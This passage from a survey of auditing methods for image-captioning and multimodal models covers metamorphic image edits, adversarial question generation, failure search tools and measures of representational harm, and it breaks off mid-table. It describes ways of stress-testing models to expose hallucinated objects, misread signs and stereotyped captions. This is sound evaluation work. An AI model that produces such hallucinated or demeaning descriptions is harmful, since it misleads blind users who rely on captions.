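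Xie, Li and Chen (2023), in *Metamorphic Testing of Image Captioning Systems via Image-Level Reduction*, object to both MetaIC and ROME. Their examples from MetaIC include an oven in a pond and an elephant in the sky. In one picture edited by ROME, some oranges are gone but their shadows remain, and in another, a cat's body is gone but its head remains.

ReIC changes the whole photograph without adding or erasing individual objects. It crops the picture, stretches it and cuts off what no longer fits, or rotates it by up to 30 degrees and trims the black corners. The new caption should still name an object from the original caption if at least 90% of the object is in view, and should leave it out if no more than 20% is. ReIC ignores objects in between, because a caption could reasonably mention a half-visible dog or leave it out. If every object named in the original caption is still in view,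 the two captions must name the same objects.

ReIC therefore needs the location of each object. MetaIC and ROME take this from human annotations, but ReIC uses an object detector. If the detector misses something that the caption mentions, ReIC captions three versions of the picture for each detected region, with that region blurred, blacked out or filled with background. If the word is missing from all three captions, ReIC takes that region as the object's location. A picture with ten detected regions then needs 30 extra captions, which an auditor of a paid service would have to pay for.

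Xie and colleagues support their claim of greater realism with examples and the argument that ReIC adds nothing to the picture. This argument is reasonable for cropping but less so for stretching, which distorts everything in view. Rotated and cropped images might be especially useful for the charity testing captions at bus stops, since many of its members' photographs are tilted or cut off.

### What the three methods detect

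The three methods give very different impressions of Azure:

| Method | Change to the photograph | Usable photographs out of 300 from COCO | Precision for Azure | Azure pairs with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaIC | Pastes in an object | 46 | 97% | 3,429 of 4,000 (86%) |
| ROME | Erases one or two objects | 256 | 88% | 1,670 of 9,250 (18%) |
| ReIC | Crops, stretches or rotates | 300 | 91% | 795 of 2,700 (29%) |

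The middle column comes from Xie and colleagues, who ran all three methods on the same 300 photographs. ReIC's results for Azure cover only COCO photographs. The ROME percentage assumes that Azure captioned all 9,250 pairs, as the totals for the five systems imply.

None of these percentages estimates how often Azure's users encountered an error. To estimate that, an auditor has to look at the photographs people take. Microsoft may have changed the service between the studies, but the edits probably account for most of the difference between the studies' results. The pairs also aren't independent. With four removable objects, ROME makes 22 pairs from 11 images, and the original photograph is in ten of them, so one mistake in its caption could count ten times.

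The methods also differ in the errors they tend to find. Across the five systems tested with ROME, 41% of errors were misidentifications, 34% were omissions and 23% were wrong quantities. The remaining 2% concerned actions or relationships, such as a caption wrongly describing a dog as on a leash tied to a backpack. Across the four research models tested with ReIC on COCO photographs, 76% of errors were omissions, 20% were misidentifications and 4% were invented objects, as calculated from Xie and colleagues' counts.

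These invented objects are hallucinations of the kind Symbal found by clustering. In one example, ReIC removed a vase from view, but the new caption still mentioned it, perhaps because the flowers were still there. Cropping revealed 140 such errors, compared with 52 for stretching and 22 for rotation. Show and Tell, the oldest of the four models, made 429 misidentifications and invented 73 objects. OFA, which made the fewest errors overall, made only 122 misidentifications but still invented 57 objects, so a better captioner can evidently still mention objects that are likely in a scene but absent from the image.

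All three methods can miss an error that appears in both captions. If a model mentions a handbag that isn't there both before and after MetaIC pastes in a dog, the captions differ only by the dog, and the pair passes. The methods can detect some omissions without anyone first deciding what users need to know, because they compare the second caption with the first. If the first caption mentions a chair and the second doesn't, although the chair is still in view, ReIC flags the pair. Such an inconsistency may or may not matter to a reader.

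Xie and colleagues provide the best evidence on what such a test misses. Three graduate students checked the captions in all of ReIC's pairs, including those it hadn't flagged. In the 2,700 Azure pairs, they found 883 violations, of which ReIC had caught 795, or 90%. The 90% covers only violations of ReIC's rules, so a nonexistent handbag mentioned in both captions wouldn't necessarily count as a miss.

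Yu and colleagues also took 100 images that had already caused errors in the systems tested with ROME and tried them on two finished products. Microsoft PowerPoint's automatic descriptions contained errors for 46 of the images, and 29 of those errors were omissions. Facebook's failed for 57, including six images that got no caption. These figures can't be used as error rates because the images were chosen for having caused errors before, but they do show that an image that causes trouble for one system is worth trying on another.

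The editing methods still work on any model that accepts an image, but the error counts are weak evidence about current products, because multimodal models are replacing the kind of captioning system these studies tested.

### Changing the image and the question together

A multimodal model also responds to the wording of the request, so a test that changes only the image can miss some failures. *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) changes both the image and the wording in three tasks: deciding whether a text matches an image, judging a statement about two images, and answering questions about an image. None of these is captioning, so the results show how newer models react to small changes, but not how well they write descriptions.

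VLTest converts an image into a 32 by 32 grid of codes from a vocabulary of small visual patterns. It replaces the most common codes with others and turns the grid back into an image, which might have slightly different colours or textures. Language models reword the question about the image, and filters remove changes that would probably alter the correct answer.

In one example, a model answered "brown" to the question "What color are the donuts?" It still answered "brown" when VLTest changed only the shading of the image or only the wording of the question, to "Which color do these donuts have?" When VLTest made both changes, the model answered "yellow". VLTest attributes a failure to the combination of changes only if the model answers the other three versions correctly.

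An automated judge, Llama-4-Maverick, first decides whether the edit changed the correct answer, without seeing the tested model's answer. It then decides whether the model's answer is wrong. In the main experiment, on four older models trained for these tasks, the judge confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 apparent failures. In another 14.8%, the edit had changed the correct answer. Graduate students who checked samples agreed with the judge on 88.8% to 94.6% of the confirmed failures, depending on the task and type of failure.

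Two edits that each leave the correct answer unchanged can also alter it when combined. This happened in 8.3% of the 110,152 apparent failures where VLTest had changed both image and text. A captioning test that combines edits therefore has to check the final image.

Duan and colleagues also tested four general-purpose models, two of them commercial. The table gives the number of confirmed failures due to the combination per 1,000 tests that changed both image and text:

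| Model | Matching text to an image | Judging a statement | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 139.5 | 121.6 | 172.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 127.3 | 125.0 | 193.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 169.0 | 148.2 | 249.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 135.6 | 111.8 | 176.4 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash are commercial services, while the two Qwen models can be downloaded. The version of GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024, so it is much older than GPT-6 Astra. Duan and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, partly because they tested each model only on examples it had initially answered correctly. The commercial results also come from few examples. GPT-4o mini's roughly 390 question-answering failures all started from the same 45 examples.

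A failure that needs both changes doesn't prove that the model handles images and words badly in combination. Each change may simply weaken its preference for the right answer until the wrong one wins. Duan and colleagues measure that preference as a margin, the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. If the two changes just add up, then

expected margin with both changes = margin with new image + margin with new question − original margin

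If the original margin is 2.0 and either change alone reduces it to 0.8, the expected margin after both changes is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2.0 = −0.4, so a failure is expected. If either change alone reduces it to 1.3, the expected margin is 0.6, and a failure would suggest that the changes interact. Of the failures that Duan and colleagues could classify this way, only 16.5% came from interactions. The calculation requires the model's internal scores for its answers, which an auditor with black-box access may not have.

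### Using an edit to test a suspected cause

The studies of MetaIC, ROME and ReIC sort errors by type but don't examine which objects or scenes make them more likely. The thousands of errors they confirmed therefore don't establish the kind of systematic error an audit looks for. Yu and colleagues varied how much a pasted object overlapped the others, but this made almost no difference for Azure, with 858 confirmed pairs out of 1,000 without any overlap and 860 with the most.

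Editing is more useful when the auditor already suspects a pattern. To test whether the bus itself leads LLaVA-1.5-7B to mention handbags that aren't there, an auditor could take 200 photographs with a bus and no handbag and erase the bus from each, leaving the pavement and people unchanged. If 32 of the original captions mention a handbag but only 12 of the new ones do, removing the bus prevented the error in at least 20 cases, provided the captions don't vary that much on their own.

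The auditor still needs a comparison, because erasing a bus also leaves a large patch of artificial background. The auditor could restore the bus and erase something else of similar size, such as a parked van. If 30 captions still mention a handbag, the bus itself probably matters. If the number again falls to 12, the cause may be the retouching or the loss of any large vehicle. ROME's program would need a small change for this test, because it never erases the largest object in a photograph, and a bus is often the largest.

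Captions can also change by chance. Before attributing a change to an edit, the auditor should caption the same unedited photographs several times and see how often the captions differ in whether they mention handbags. Similarly, when testing the commercial models, Duan and colleagues repeated each apparent failure five times and counted it only if the answer was wrong at least three times. Between 2.3% and 4.7% of the starting examples produced varying answers even when the content was unchanged.

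An auditor who has downloaded the model can sometimes investigate where in it an error began. When MetaIC pasted a black horse next to a black bear, the model Show, Attend and Tell described two bears. Yu and colleagues checked which parts of the image the model had weighted most when it produced the word "bear", and found that these included both animals. In an image with one giraffe and some horses, Oscar's caption mentioned "a couple of giraffes". The box its object detector drew around the giraffe also included much of the horses, so the error probably began in the part of the system that processes the image. In another image, the detector correctly found a bowl on a frisbee but the caption left out the bowl, so that error probably began in the part that generates the caption.

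## Searching for failures with human testers and with other models

Yu and colleagues traced a few captioning errors to the part of the system where they began. Nushi and colleagues looked for such connections across 1,000 photographs. Their method, Pandora, compares what people see in a photograph with what the captioning system detects in it, and uses both to describe when captions fail.

### Comparing what people see with what the system detects

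Nushi and colleagues drew the photographs at random from COCO and captioned them with the three-part system described earlier, which starts with a detector that lists words for the image. Online workers then judged whether each caption would be a satisfactory description for a visually impaired person. They also corrected the detector's list of objects and activities, so every photograph had both the original list and a corrected one.

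Pandora groups photographs with similar lists and trains a decision tree for each group. The tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions whose answers predict whether the caption will be satisfactory. An auditor can read the questions as a description of when the system fails.

The workers accepted 57.8% of the captions, but the rate varied widely between groups. They accepted every caption in the vegetable group, 80% in the baseball group and 45.5% in a group showing men with phones, ties or hats. When Pandora grouped the photographs by the detector's words instead, the acceptance rate for baseball fell to 62.8%. The detector evidently reported baseball in photographs of other things, which led to wrong captions.

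The detector made the same kind of mistake with cats, reporting one in 20% of the photographs when only 3.8% contained one. At least four out of five of these reports were therefore false, so a reported cat was a useful sign that the system had misinterpreted the photograph. Similarly, captions in the baseball group were usually wrong if the detector had also reported a kite.

Captions of kitchen photographs often failed when somebody was standing. Nushi and colleagues looked at these photographs and found that people preferred captions that named a more specific activity, such as cooking, to "standing", which was true but not very useful. Symbal would miss this pattern because it detects only false statements.

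A single tree for all the photographs, using the people's lists, predicted the workers' verdict correctly 59.7% of the time, hardly better than the 57.8% expected from always guessing "satisfactory". Separate trees for each group were right 75.6% of the time, so the conditions of failure seem to differ between kinds of scene. However, part of the gain comes from knowing that some scenes are easier. For photographs of trains, the tree was right 77.5% of the time, and always guessing the same verdict would have been right 77.4% of the time.

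Pandora's groups were also small. The 1,000 photographs were split into 30 groups of about 33 each, so a single branch of a tree may depend on a few captions. An auditor should treat each branch as a suggestion to test on new images. Many multimodal models also have no separate detector, so an auditor would have only the people's lists.

### How AdaVision moves towards failures

Pandora analyzes a fixed sample. If the sample contains three photographs of oven mitts and the captions for two of them are wrong, Pandora cannot fetch more oven mitts. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, a tool that can fetch more images. A person directs the search, and AdaVision uses each failure to choose the next images.

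Suppose someone testing the captioning app types "a person waiting at a bus stop" into AdaVision. AdaVision converts the phrase into a list of numbers with CLIP, a model that gives similar numbers to images and texts with similar content. It retrieves the closest images from LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion images and their accompanying text from the web, and runs the captioning model on them. The tester marks some captions as passed or failed and sets aside images that don't fit the phrase.

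For the next round, AdaVision picks up to three of the marked images, preferring failures, and mixes their numbers in random proportions. It combines the result with the numbers for the phrase to make a new search query:

query = [sin((1 − λ)α) / sin α] × images + [sin(λα) / sin α] × phrase

Here α is the angle between the two lists of numbers and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The query is the original phrase when λ is 1, the mixture of images when λ is 0, and usually something in between. If the model fails on people holding umbrellas, the next images will tend to contain more umbrellas, even though the tester never typed "umbrella". The tester can then rename the topic "a person with an umbrella at a bus stop" and see whether the failures continue.

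AdaVision also trains two small classifiers on the tester's marks after every round. One predicts which new captions will fail, and the other predicts which images are off topic. The tool shows likely failures first, so the tester spends less time on correct captions.

In a second loop, AdaVision generates new topics by prompting GPT-3, an older language model from OpenAI, for ideas such as unexpected places to see an object or conditions that would make it hard to see. It then prompts GPT-3 again, adding the topics that have caused the most failures so far. The tester decides which suggestions to explore, so dismissing a silly one takes little time. Of the 34 people who used the suggestions in Gao and colleagues' study, 24 found them helpful.

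### What eight testers found in captions

Only eight of the study's forty participants tested captions. Their model was OFA-Huge, a downloadable model from Alibaba that was then the best on COCO's captioning benchmark. Gao and colleagues told them to imagine a product for visually impaired customers and to look for failures in scenes from a kitchen or an elementary school. A caption counted as a failure only if it got an object or action wrong in a way that would badly mislead such a customer, so errors in number, colour, age or gender were excluded.

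Each tester spent 20 minutes with AdaVision and 20 minutes with a simpler version that searched by phrase alone. They used a different location each time, and Gao and colleagues varied the order. A topic counted as a bug once it reached ten failures, after which the tester was supposed to move on.

The testers found that OFA-Huge misidentified oven mitts and musical instruments held near the mouth. They also found more failures with AdaVision than without it. The effect size was large, at 0.967, meaning the average gain was about as large as the spread of the gains between testers, but eight people are too few to measure it precisely.

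Gao and colleagues report how many failures the testers found but not what share of new captions in each topic was wrong, so the study gives no failure rate for oven mitts. To get one, an auditor would have to collect new photographs of oven mitts and caption all of them.

The other 32 people tested a classifier or an object detector:

| Task | Tested model | Testers | Example of a failure | Effect size |
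|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | OFA-Huge | 8 | Misidentified oven mitts | 0.967 |
| Classification | ViT-H/14 | 16 | Labelled a kitchen counter as a microwave | 0.588 |
| Object detection | Google Cloud Vision | 16 | Missed stop signs partly covered by snow | 0.882 |

Google Cloud Vision is the only commercial service in the table, and the testers used it to locate objects, not to write captions. Across all three tasks, 28 of the 40 testers found at least one bug with AdaVision, compared with 16 without it. Twelve found two or more with AdaVision, and one did without it.

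All the testers had taken a graduate-level course in machine learning or a related field. They had to guess what would mislead a blind customer, and a blind person might have chosen other topics or put the wrong numbers back on the list.

### Human topics and automatic clusters

Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision with Domino, an automatic method that clusters a classifier's errors and writes a short description of each cluster. They used image classifiers for this, so the results apply to captioning only by analogy. Each method supplied 30 topics, five for each of six objects such as bananas and brooms. Gao and colleagues then collected 50 new images for each usable topic and counted the failures:

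| Source of the images | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| A generic phrase, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet, the classifiers' usual test set | 11.5% | 23.7% |
| Domino, first way of writing descriptions | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, second way | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Domino's topics were at most slightly harder than ordinary test images. Many also made no sense or left out the object in question. For ViT-H/14 and ResNet-50, Gao and colleagues rejected 61.6% of the descriptions written the first way and 33.3% of those written the second way. One rejected description was "a photo of skiing at sandal". Even a sensible description can miss the cause of the failures. "A woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" describes its cluster well enough, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images that matched it. A person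 using AdaVision would have noticed this after a few images and changed the topic.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of human judgement, though. AdaVision had billions of images as well as a person, while Domino had only ImageNet's validation images, on which strong classifiers make few errors. A clustering method with access to AdaVision's images might have done much better. Gao and colleagues also kept the five AdaVision topics with the most failures for each object, and one of the researchers did the testing for two of the six objects. The new images reduce the risk that a topic looked bad by chance.

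Topics found with ViT-H/14 also caused many failures in ResNet-50, which nobody had searched for failures. This is encouraging because an auditor could find topics cheaply with a downloadable captioning model and then try them on a paid service.

Gao and colleagues then trained ViT-H/14 on 600 images from its 30 failing topics. Its accuracy on new images from those topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, while its accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%. Training on 600 ordinary images of the same objects raised accuracy on the failing topics to 82.5%, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on having found the failures. This result is for a classifier. Training a captioning model this way would also require someone to write correct captions, because testers only mark which captions failed.

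### Sentences that an encoder treats as the same

A search can also start from pairs of inputs, without a person marking failures. If a system responds the same way to two sentences with different meanings, at least one response must be wrong. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) uses this rule to find failures in text-to-image systems. Like metamorphic testing, the rule doesn't require anyone to know the correct output.

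The MultiMon method looks for pairs of sentences that CLIP's text encoder encodes almost identically. To exclude pairs that mean the same thing, it keeps only those that a second text encoder, DistilRoBERTa, encodes very differently. One such pair is "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". MultiMon gives a language model 150 of these pairs and asks what kinds of failure they have in common. The language model then writes new pairs of each kind, and MultiMon checks whether CLIP confuses those too.

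With GPT-4 as the language model, Tong and colleagues found 14 systematic failures, including trouble with negation, quantities, positions and the order of events. For 12 of them, CLIP confused at least half of the new pairs. Some of the 14 were already known from earlier research, so GPT-4 might have been repeating its training data. To check this, Tong and colleagues asked language models for likely failures without showing them any pairs, and the models named only two of the 14.

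Tong and colleagues tried 100 new pairs on image generators, choosing one of four at random for each pair. Three were versions of Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, and the fourth was the commercial Midjourney 5.1. Two of the researchers judged the images without knowing which pairs came from MultiMon. At least one of the two images was wrong for 80% of the pairs, compared with about 20% for pairs written without the search. The paper also shows individual failures from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Because the generators used the same or similar encoders, one search exposed failures in several.

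This is only indirect evidence about captioning. An image generator starts with a sentence and a captioning model starts with an image, so an encoder that confuses "few cups" with "many cups" in text may still distinguish the photographs. An auditor could apply the same rule to images by searching for pairs of photographs that an image encoder treats as nearly the same, although one shows a closed bus stop and the other an open one. CLIP is a common choice of image encoder in multimodal models, so several captioning models might share a failure found this way. Tong and colleagues didn't test this.

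### Automatic searches for objects that are not there

*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) automated a search like AdaVision's. It starts with the name of an object and looks for real images in which a multimodal model wrongly claims to see that object. The model always gets the same question about the object, such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?", and an object detector checks whether the object is there.

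In one version, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might fool the tested model, and DASH retrieves matching images from the web. In the other, DASH generates 50 artificial images to use as search queries. It adjusts each one to reduce

−log P(the model answers "yes") − log(1 − P(the detector finds the object))

The first term is small when the model assigns a high probability to a leopard being in the image, and the second is small when the detector finds none. DASH then searches for real photographs similar to the artificial image. If the model wrongly reports a leopard in one of them, DASH retrieves 50 similar photographs to check whether the failure recurs. The version with artificial images needs access to the model's weights, but the version with written descriptions needs only the model's answers.

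Augustin and colleagues ran DASH for 380 kinds of object on three downloadable models. It found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. Some of the errors are easy to understand, such as reporting a water cannon in pictures of fireboats. Others would hardly occur to a human tester. For example, PaliGemma, one of the three models, reported a leopard in pictures of beads.

PaliGemma might mention a leopard in a photograph of beads only when somebody asks about one, so a false "yes" to a direct question doesn't show that its captions contain the same error. An auditor could check by asking for ordinary captions of the bead photographs from DASH and counting how many mention a leopard.

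### Training a model to ask difficult questions

Unlike DASH, which varies only the image, Jain and colleagues train a model to ask different questions about the same image. They use reinforcement learning, which scores each of the model's outputs and gradually makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

The questioner looks at a photograph and writes two questions about it. The tested model answers them, and a third model, the verifier, decides whether each question was valid and each answer correct. A valid question is grammatical, asks one thing, requires the image and has one clear answer. The score for a question is

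R = a × (d₁ + d₂) × V × (1 − C) − b × (1 − V)

V is 1 if the question is valid and 0 if it isn't. C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The size of the reward is set by a, and the size of the penalty by b. A valid question that the model answers correctly scores 0, and an invalid question scores −b.

The other two terms reward variety. The first, d₁, is higher the less a question resembles earlier questions about the same image that the model got wrong. The second, d₂, is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of recorded questions that began with the same two words. After nine questions beginning "How many", a tenth gets a d₂ of 0.1, while a question whose first two words are new gets 1.

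Jain and colleagues used 1,000 COCO photographs and, in the main experiment, the downloadable model Qwen2.5-VL-3B as both questioner and tested model. Training raised the share of the questioner's valid questions that found a failure from 32.2% to 47.6%. The best method without reinforcement learning reached 39.9%. The trained questioner covered 126 visual skills, such as reading a label or judging whether something is damaged, compared with at most 109 for the other methods.

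Without the variety terms, the failure rate rose to 66.7%, but the questioner covered only 108 skills because it kept asking the same few kinds of question. An auditor who looked only at the failure rate would have chosen the less informative search.

All the models that Jain and colleagues tested had trouble with signs, logos and labels. Even Qwen3-VL-8B, the largest of them, failed on about half of the questions about signs. The charity would want to follow this up, because a traveller at a closed bus stop depends on the notice. It would still need to check whether the model also misreads signs when writing captions.

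### Who checks the answers

All of these percentages depend on a judge. Jain and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking as the verifier during training, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge for the main results. The questioner therefore couldn't inflate the percentages just by learning which correct answers the training verifier tends to reject, though the two judges may share some weaknesses.

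People agreed with Gemini on 80% of 2,000 decisions about whether a question was valid and on 75% of 1,200 decisions about whether an answer was wrong. Jain and colleagues call this strong agreement, which seems too strong a description. If people and Gemini each accepted about 83% of the questions, they would agree on about 72% by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.3. If each marked half of the answers as wrong, kappa would be 0.5. The trained questioner probably finds more failures, but a person should check each one before an auditor reports it.

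In *Differences That Matter*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained a questioner without a verifier. Their method, AuditDM, writes questions and prompts an image generator for new or edited images. The reward is 1 when the tested model's answer differs in meaning from that of the reference models, and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues assume that a question makes sense if the reference models agree on the answer, and that the tested model is rarely right when the reference models are all wrong.

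AuditDM produced 20,000 new question-image pairs for PaliGemma2-3B, and 91.1% of them exposed an error. The rate was 21.4% for the same system without the training. For this count, Liu and colleagues took the correct answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 rather than from the reference models, and people checked the cases in which Gemini and GPT-5 disagreed. This is a stronger check than the training reward, but it would still miss an error that both models share.

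The reward misses errors that all the models share, and an audit needs to find those too. If every model wrongly mentions a handbag beside a bus, they all agree, and AuditDM gets no reward for finding the error. The reference models were other versions of PaliGemma2 and Gemma3, both from Google, so some shared errors are likely. AuditDM is better suited to finding how one model differs from others. For example, it found that the largest PaliGemma2, with 28 billion parameters, did worse than the 3-billion version on some questions about counting, colours and absent objects.

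Developers can run similar searches on their own models before release. *VisionPsy-Nano* (Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) describes a small multimodal model for phones and the larger model that tested it. The larger model generates questions, grades the answers and rewrites a catalogue of weaknesses after each round. Hashmi and colleagues started the catalogue with their own guesses, but the search later rewrote all of them and added kinds of failure they hadn't listed, including hallucinations and gibberish arithmetic. The search uses no reinforcement learning, so an outside auditor could copy it with black-box access.

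### Judging what matters and covering more ground

Jain and colleagues argue that human testers tend to notice prominent objects and overlook small details. The leopard beads support their point, since a tester with 20 minutes is unlikely to try beads. But an automatic search can't separate important failures from trivial ones unless somebody defines what matters. For example, Jain and colleagues' trained model generated a question about a traffic light that was directly left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. A wrong answer may reveal a real weakness, but few blind travellers will ask such a question.

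Gao and colleagues' testers started with a particular use and looked for errors that could harm someone. The weakness of this approach is that a person can explore only a small number of topics. For the bus-stop audit, it would make sense to use a machine to generate a long list of possible failures and have people who rely on captions choose which ones to pursue. They would presumably give misread signs a much higher priority than leopards among beads.

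Both kinds of search are limited by the images they draw on. AdaVision and DASH retrieve pictures from the web, and Jain and colleagues used COCO. If these sources contain few tilted photographs with a thumb over the lens, a search may never find the failures that the charity's members encounter every day.

### Why the failure rates do not describe ordinary use

An adaptive search works by spending most of its time where the model fails, so the share of failures it finds depends on the search as much as on the model. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-VL-8B failed on 23.7%, 26.8%, 29.4% or 39.0% of valid questions, depending on the questioner's size and training. None of these is Qwen3-VL-8B's failure rate in normal use. Likewise, AuditDM's result does not mean that PaliGemma2-3B is normally wrong nine times out of ten.

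The size of the bias is easy to calculate when the search follows a known rule. Hashmi and colleagues choose the source of the next image with a probability proportional to

0.35 / (number of sources) + 0.65 × (failure rate so far)

Suppose there are two sources, night photographs and day photographs, and a model fails on 40% of the first and 10% of the second. The rule gives 0.435 for night and 0.24 for day, so about 64% of the test images will be night photographs. The failure rate in the search will be about 29%. If users take only one photograph in ten at night, the failure rate for them is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13%.

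An auditor who knows these probabilities can correct the result by giving each night photograph a weight of 0.1 / 0.64, or about 0.16, and each day photograph a weight of 0.9 / 0.36, or 2.5. The weighted failure rate is then 13% again. *Active Testing* (2021) uses weights based on this idea to estimate a model's average error from a few deliberately chosen examples. It gives every example at least a small chance of selection to avoid placing an enormous weight on one that is rarely chosen. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) compares estimates with and without such weights over 1,000 repetitions. The unweighted estimates were biased, while the weighted ones had an average error close to zero.

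The correction doesn't work for most of the searches described here, because nobody knows the probability that a tester will think of oven mitts, and a trained questioner generates questions that were never in any collection. Pandora's 57.8% is a fair estimate for COCO because Nushi and colleagues chose the photographs at random. The charity would need a random sample of its members' photographs to learn how often the captioning app misreads signs for them.

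## Measuring how captions describe people

The charity could use a random sample to estimate how often captions are wrong, but a caption can also do harm without containing a mistake. Suppose a member photographs somebody waiting in a wheelchair, and the app produces the caption "A woman waits at a bus stop". The caption fits the picture, but "woman" is a guess from the person's appearance, and the wheelchair isn't mentioned. One such caption may be harmless, but if the model regularly leaves out wheelchairs while mentioning pushchairs and bicycles, wheelchair users will be largely missing from its descriptions.

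Symbal would miss both problems, because nothing in the picture contradicts "woman" and the method doesn't detect omissions. Comparing the caption with a reference wouldn't reveal them if the person who wrote the reference made the same guess and left out the same thing.

*Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) studies representational harms, which occur when some social groups are shown less favourably than others, affecting what people believe about them. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contrasts them with harms such as unfairly denying somebody a job or a loan. Because representational harms affect the standing of a whole group, an auditor often has to compare many captions to detect one.

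Wang and colleagues distinguish five types:

| Harm | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denying self-identification | Imposing an identity on people without their consent | Calling a non-binary person a woman |
| Reifying social groups | Treating the link between appearance and group as natural and fixed | Treating short hair as proof that somebody is a man |
| Stereotyping | Repeating oversimplified beliefs that keep a group in a lower position | Calling a female doctor a nurse |
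| Erasing | Failing to recognize a group's members, or things associated with the group | Leaving out wheelchairs |
| Demeaning | Presenting a group as less deserving of respect | Calling Black men "boys" |

### What Wang and colleagues measured

Wang and colleagues tried their measurements on VinVL, one of the research models that MetaIC tested. They used 17,360 photographs from COCO and 14,560 images from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with their accompanying descriptions. They stress that they wanted to develop measurements, not to audit VinVL.

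The study had four records of each COCO image: labels from people, labels from VinVL's vision component, captions from people and VinVL's caption. Comparing these can help locate the source of a harm. For example, if VinVL's caption omits a person whom its vision component labelled, the vision component did not cause the omission.

The paper itself gives results for stereotyping and demeaning. Wang and colleagues put the other three types in an online supplement because the techniques for measuring them resemble earlier ones for image tagging.

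To look for stereotypes, the researchers started with words that didn't belong in a caption, reasoning that a model may fill gaps with stereotypes. They counted words for things no image can show, words more specific than the human labels, and words for objects missing from those labels. At least one such word appeared in 65% of the captions for COCO and 79% of those for Conceptual Captions, which lacks these labels, so the researchers used its human captions instead. For COCO, 68% of the cases were hallucinations.

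Wang and colleagues call these figures upper bounds because some of their assumptions failed. Human labels leave out many things in the picture. WordNet, the dictionary database they used to compare words, also classes "street" as a kind of road, so a caption could count as too specific for mentioning a street.

To find the cases most likely to involve stereotypes, they gave each word a score for each social group:

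score = P(group and word) − P(group) × P(word)

The score is above 0 if the word and the group occur together more often than they would by chance. For example, if 30% of images involve women and 4% involve kitchens, they would occur together in 1.2% of images by chance. If they occur together in 2%, the score is 0.008. Wang and colleagues kept words that scored above 0.005 for some group and then ranked them by how often they were false.

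This cutoff favours common words. If the probabilities are shares of all the images, a word that occurs in 0.4% of them can't score above 0.004, even if it occurs with only one group. In the COCO set, a model could wrongly mention a gun in captions for 50 pictures of Black people and nowhere else, and the filter would discard the pattern. An auditor should use a lower cutoff for words that could cause serious harm.

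Their other main test for stereotypes covers correct words. For each of the 500 most common kinds of object, they tested whether VinVL was more likely to mention it when it appeared with people of one gender or skin tone, allowing for its size and position in the picture. They found differences for 23 kinds of object by gender and 20 by skin tone. For instance, VinVL mentioned ties less often when the largest person in the picture was a woman.

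These counts are weak evidence of stereotyping, since chance alone would produce about 25 differences in 500 comparisons. The result for dresses can also be explained without stereotyping in some pictures, where a man stands in front and someone behind him wears the dress. The result for ties is more convincing, because Wang and colleagues show examples of women in the foreground whose ties VinVL left out.

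### Demeaning words and missing people

For demeaning captions, Wang and colleagues counted three kinds of wording: words from lists of insults, the noun "female" for a woman, and four specific harms. The four were calling Black men "boys", calling women "girls", calling Black people animals, and mentioning a nonexistent weapon in a picture of a Black person. The table includes Wang and colleagues' count of "female" from the published version of the paper:

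| Captions containing | VinVL, COCO | People, COCO | VinVL, Conceptual Captions | People, Conceptual Captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word from the lists | 0 | 58 | 28 | 37 |
| One of the four harms | 27 | 178 | 45 | Not given |
| "Female" as a noun | 0 | 33 | 2 | 9 |

(The paper gives the 37 as a second figure for COCO, evidently by mistake.)

VinVL did better than people on every comparison, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its less varied wording. For COCO, part of the difference may also arise because each photograph has five human captions and only one from VinVL. Most of the cases in the middle row involved calling women "girls".

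The word-list counts depend heavily on how the auditor treats words with several meanings. VinVL's count of zero on COCO assumes that each word has its most common meaning. The count is 977 if the auditor includes every word with any demeaning meaning. One of the 28 captions from Conceptual Captions mentions a "crazy clown", which may be a fair description of the picture.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether VinVL's captions left people out entirely. The captions left out people with darker skin 1.1 percentage points more often than people with lighter skin, but the margin of error was 1.6 points, so the result is consistent with no difference and also with one of 2.7 points. In a similar check on Conceptual Captions, the software classified the word "pop" in one human caption as a word for a father and incorrectly reported a missing mention of a person.

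The labels for gender and skin tone came from *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021). Annotators had labelled the largest person in each picture as male or female, and as darker-skinned or lighter-skinned. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may not match how the people see themselves, and that using them may have erased or mislabelled some people. They found no particularly surprising harms, but caution that testing on COCO can't show how a model describes scenes missing from that dataset.

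### Why one harm needs several measurements

Katzman and colleagues studied image tagging, where a system attaches single words to a picture instead of writing a sentence. They group existing measurements into five approaches and argue that researchers can use each one to study any of the four group harms in the earlier table. (They treat denying self-identification as a harm to individuals that can lead to the other four.) Their examples for erasure show how different the approaches are:

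| Approach | What the auditor examines | Example of erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence | Whether known problems occur at all | The available tags include "Bible" but not "Quran" or "Torah" |
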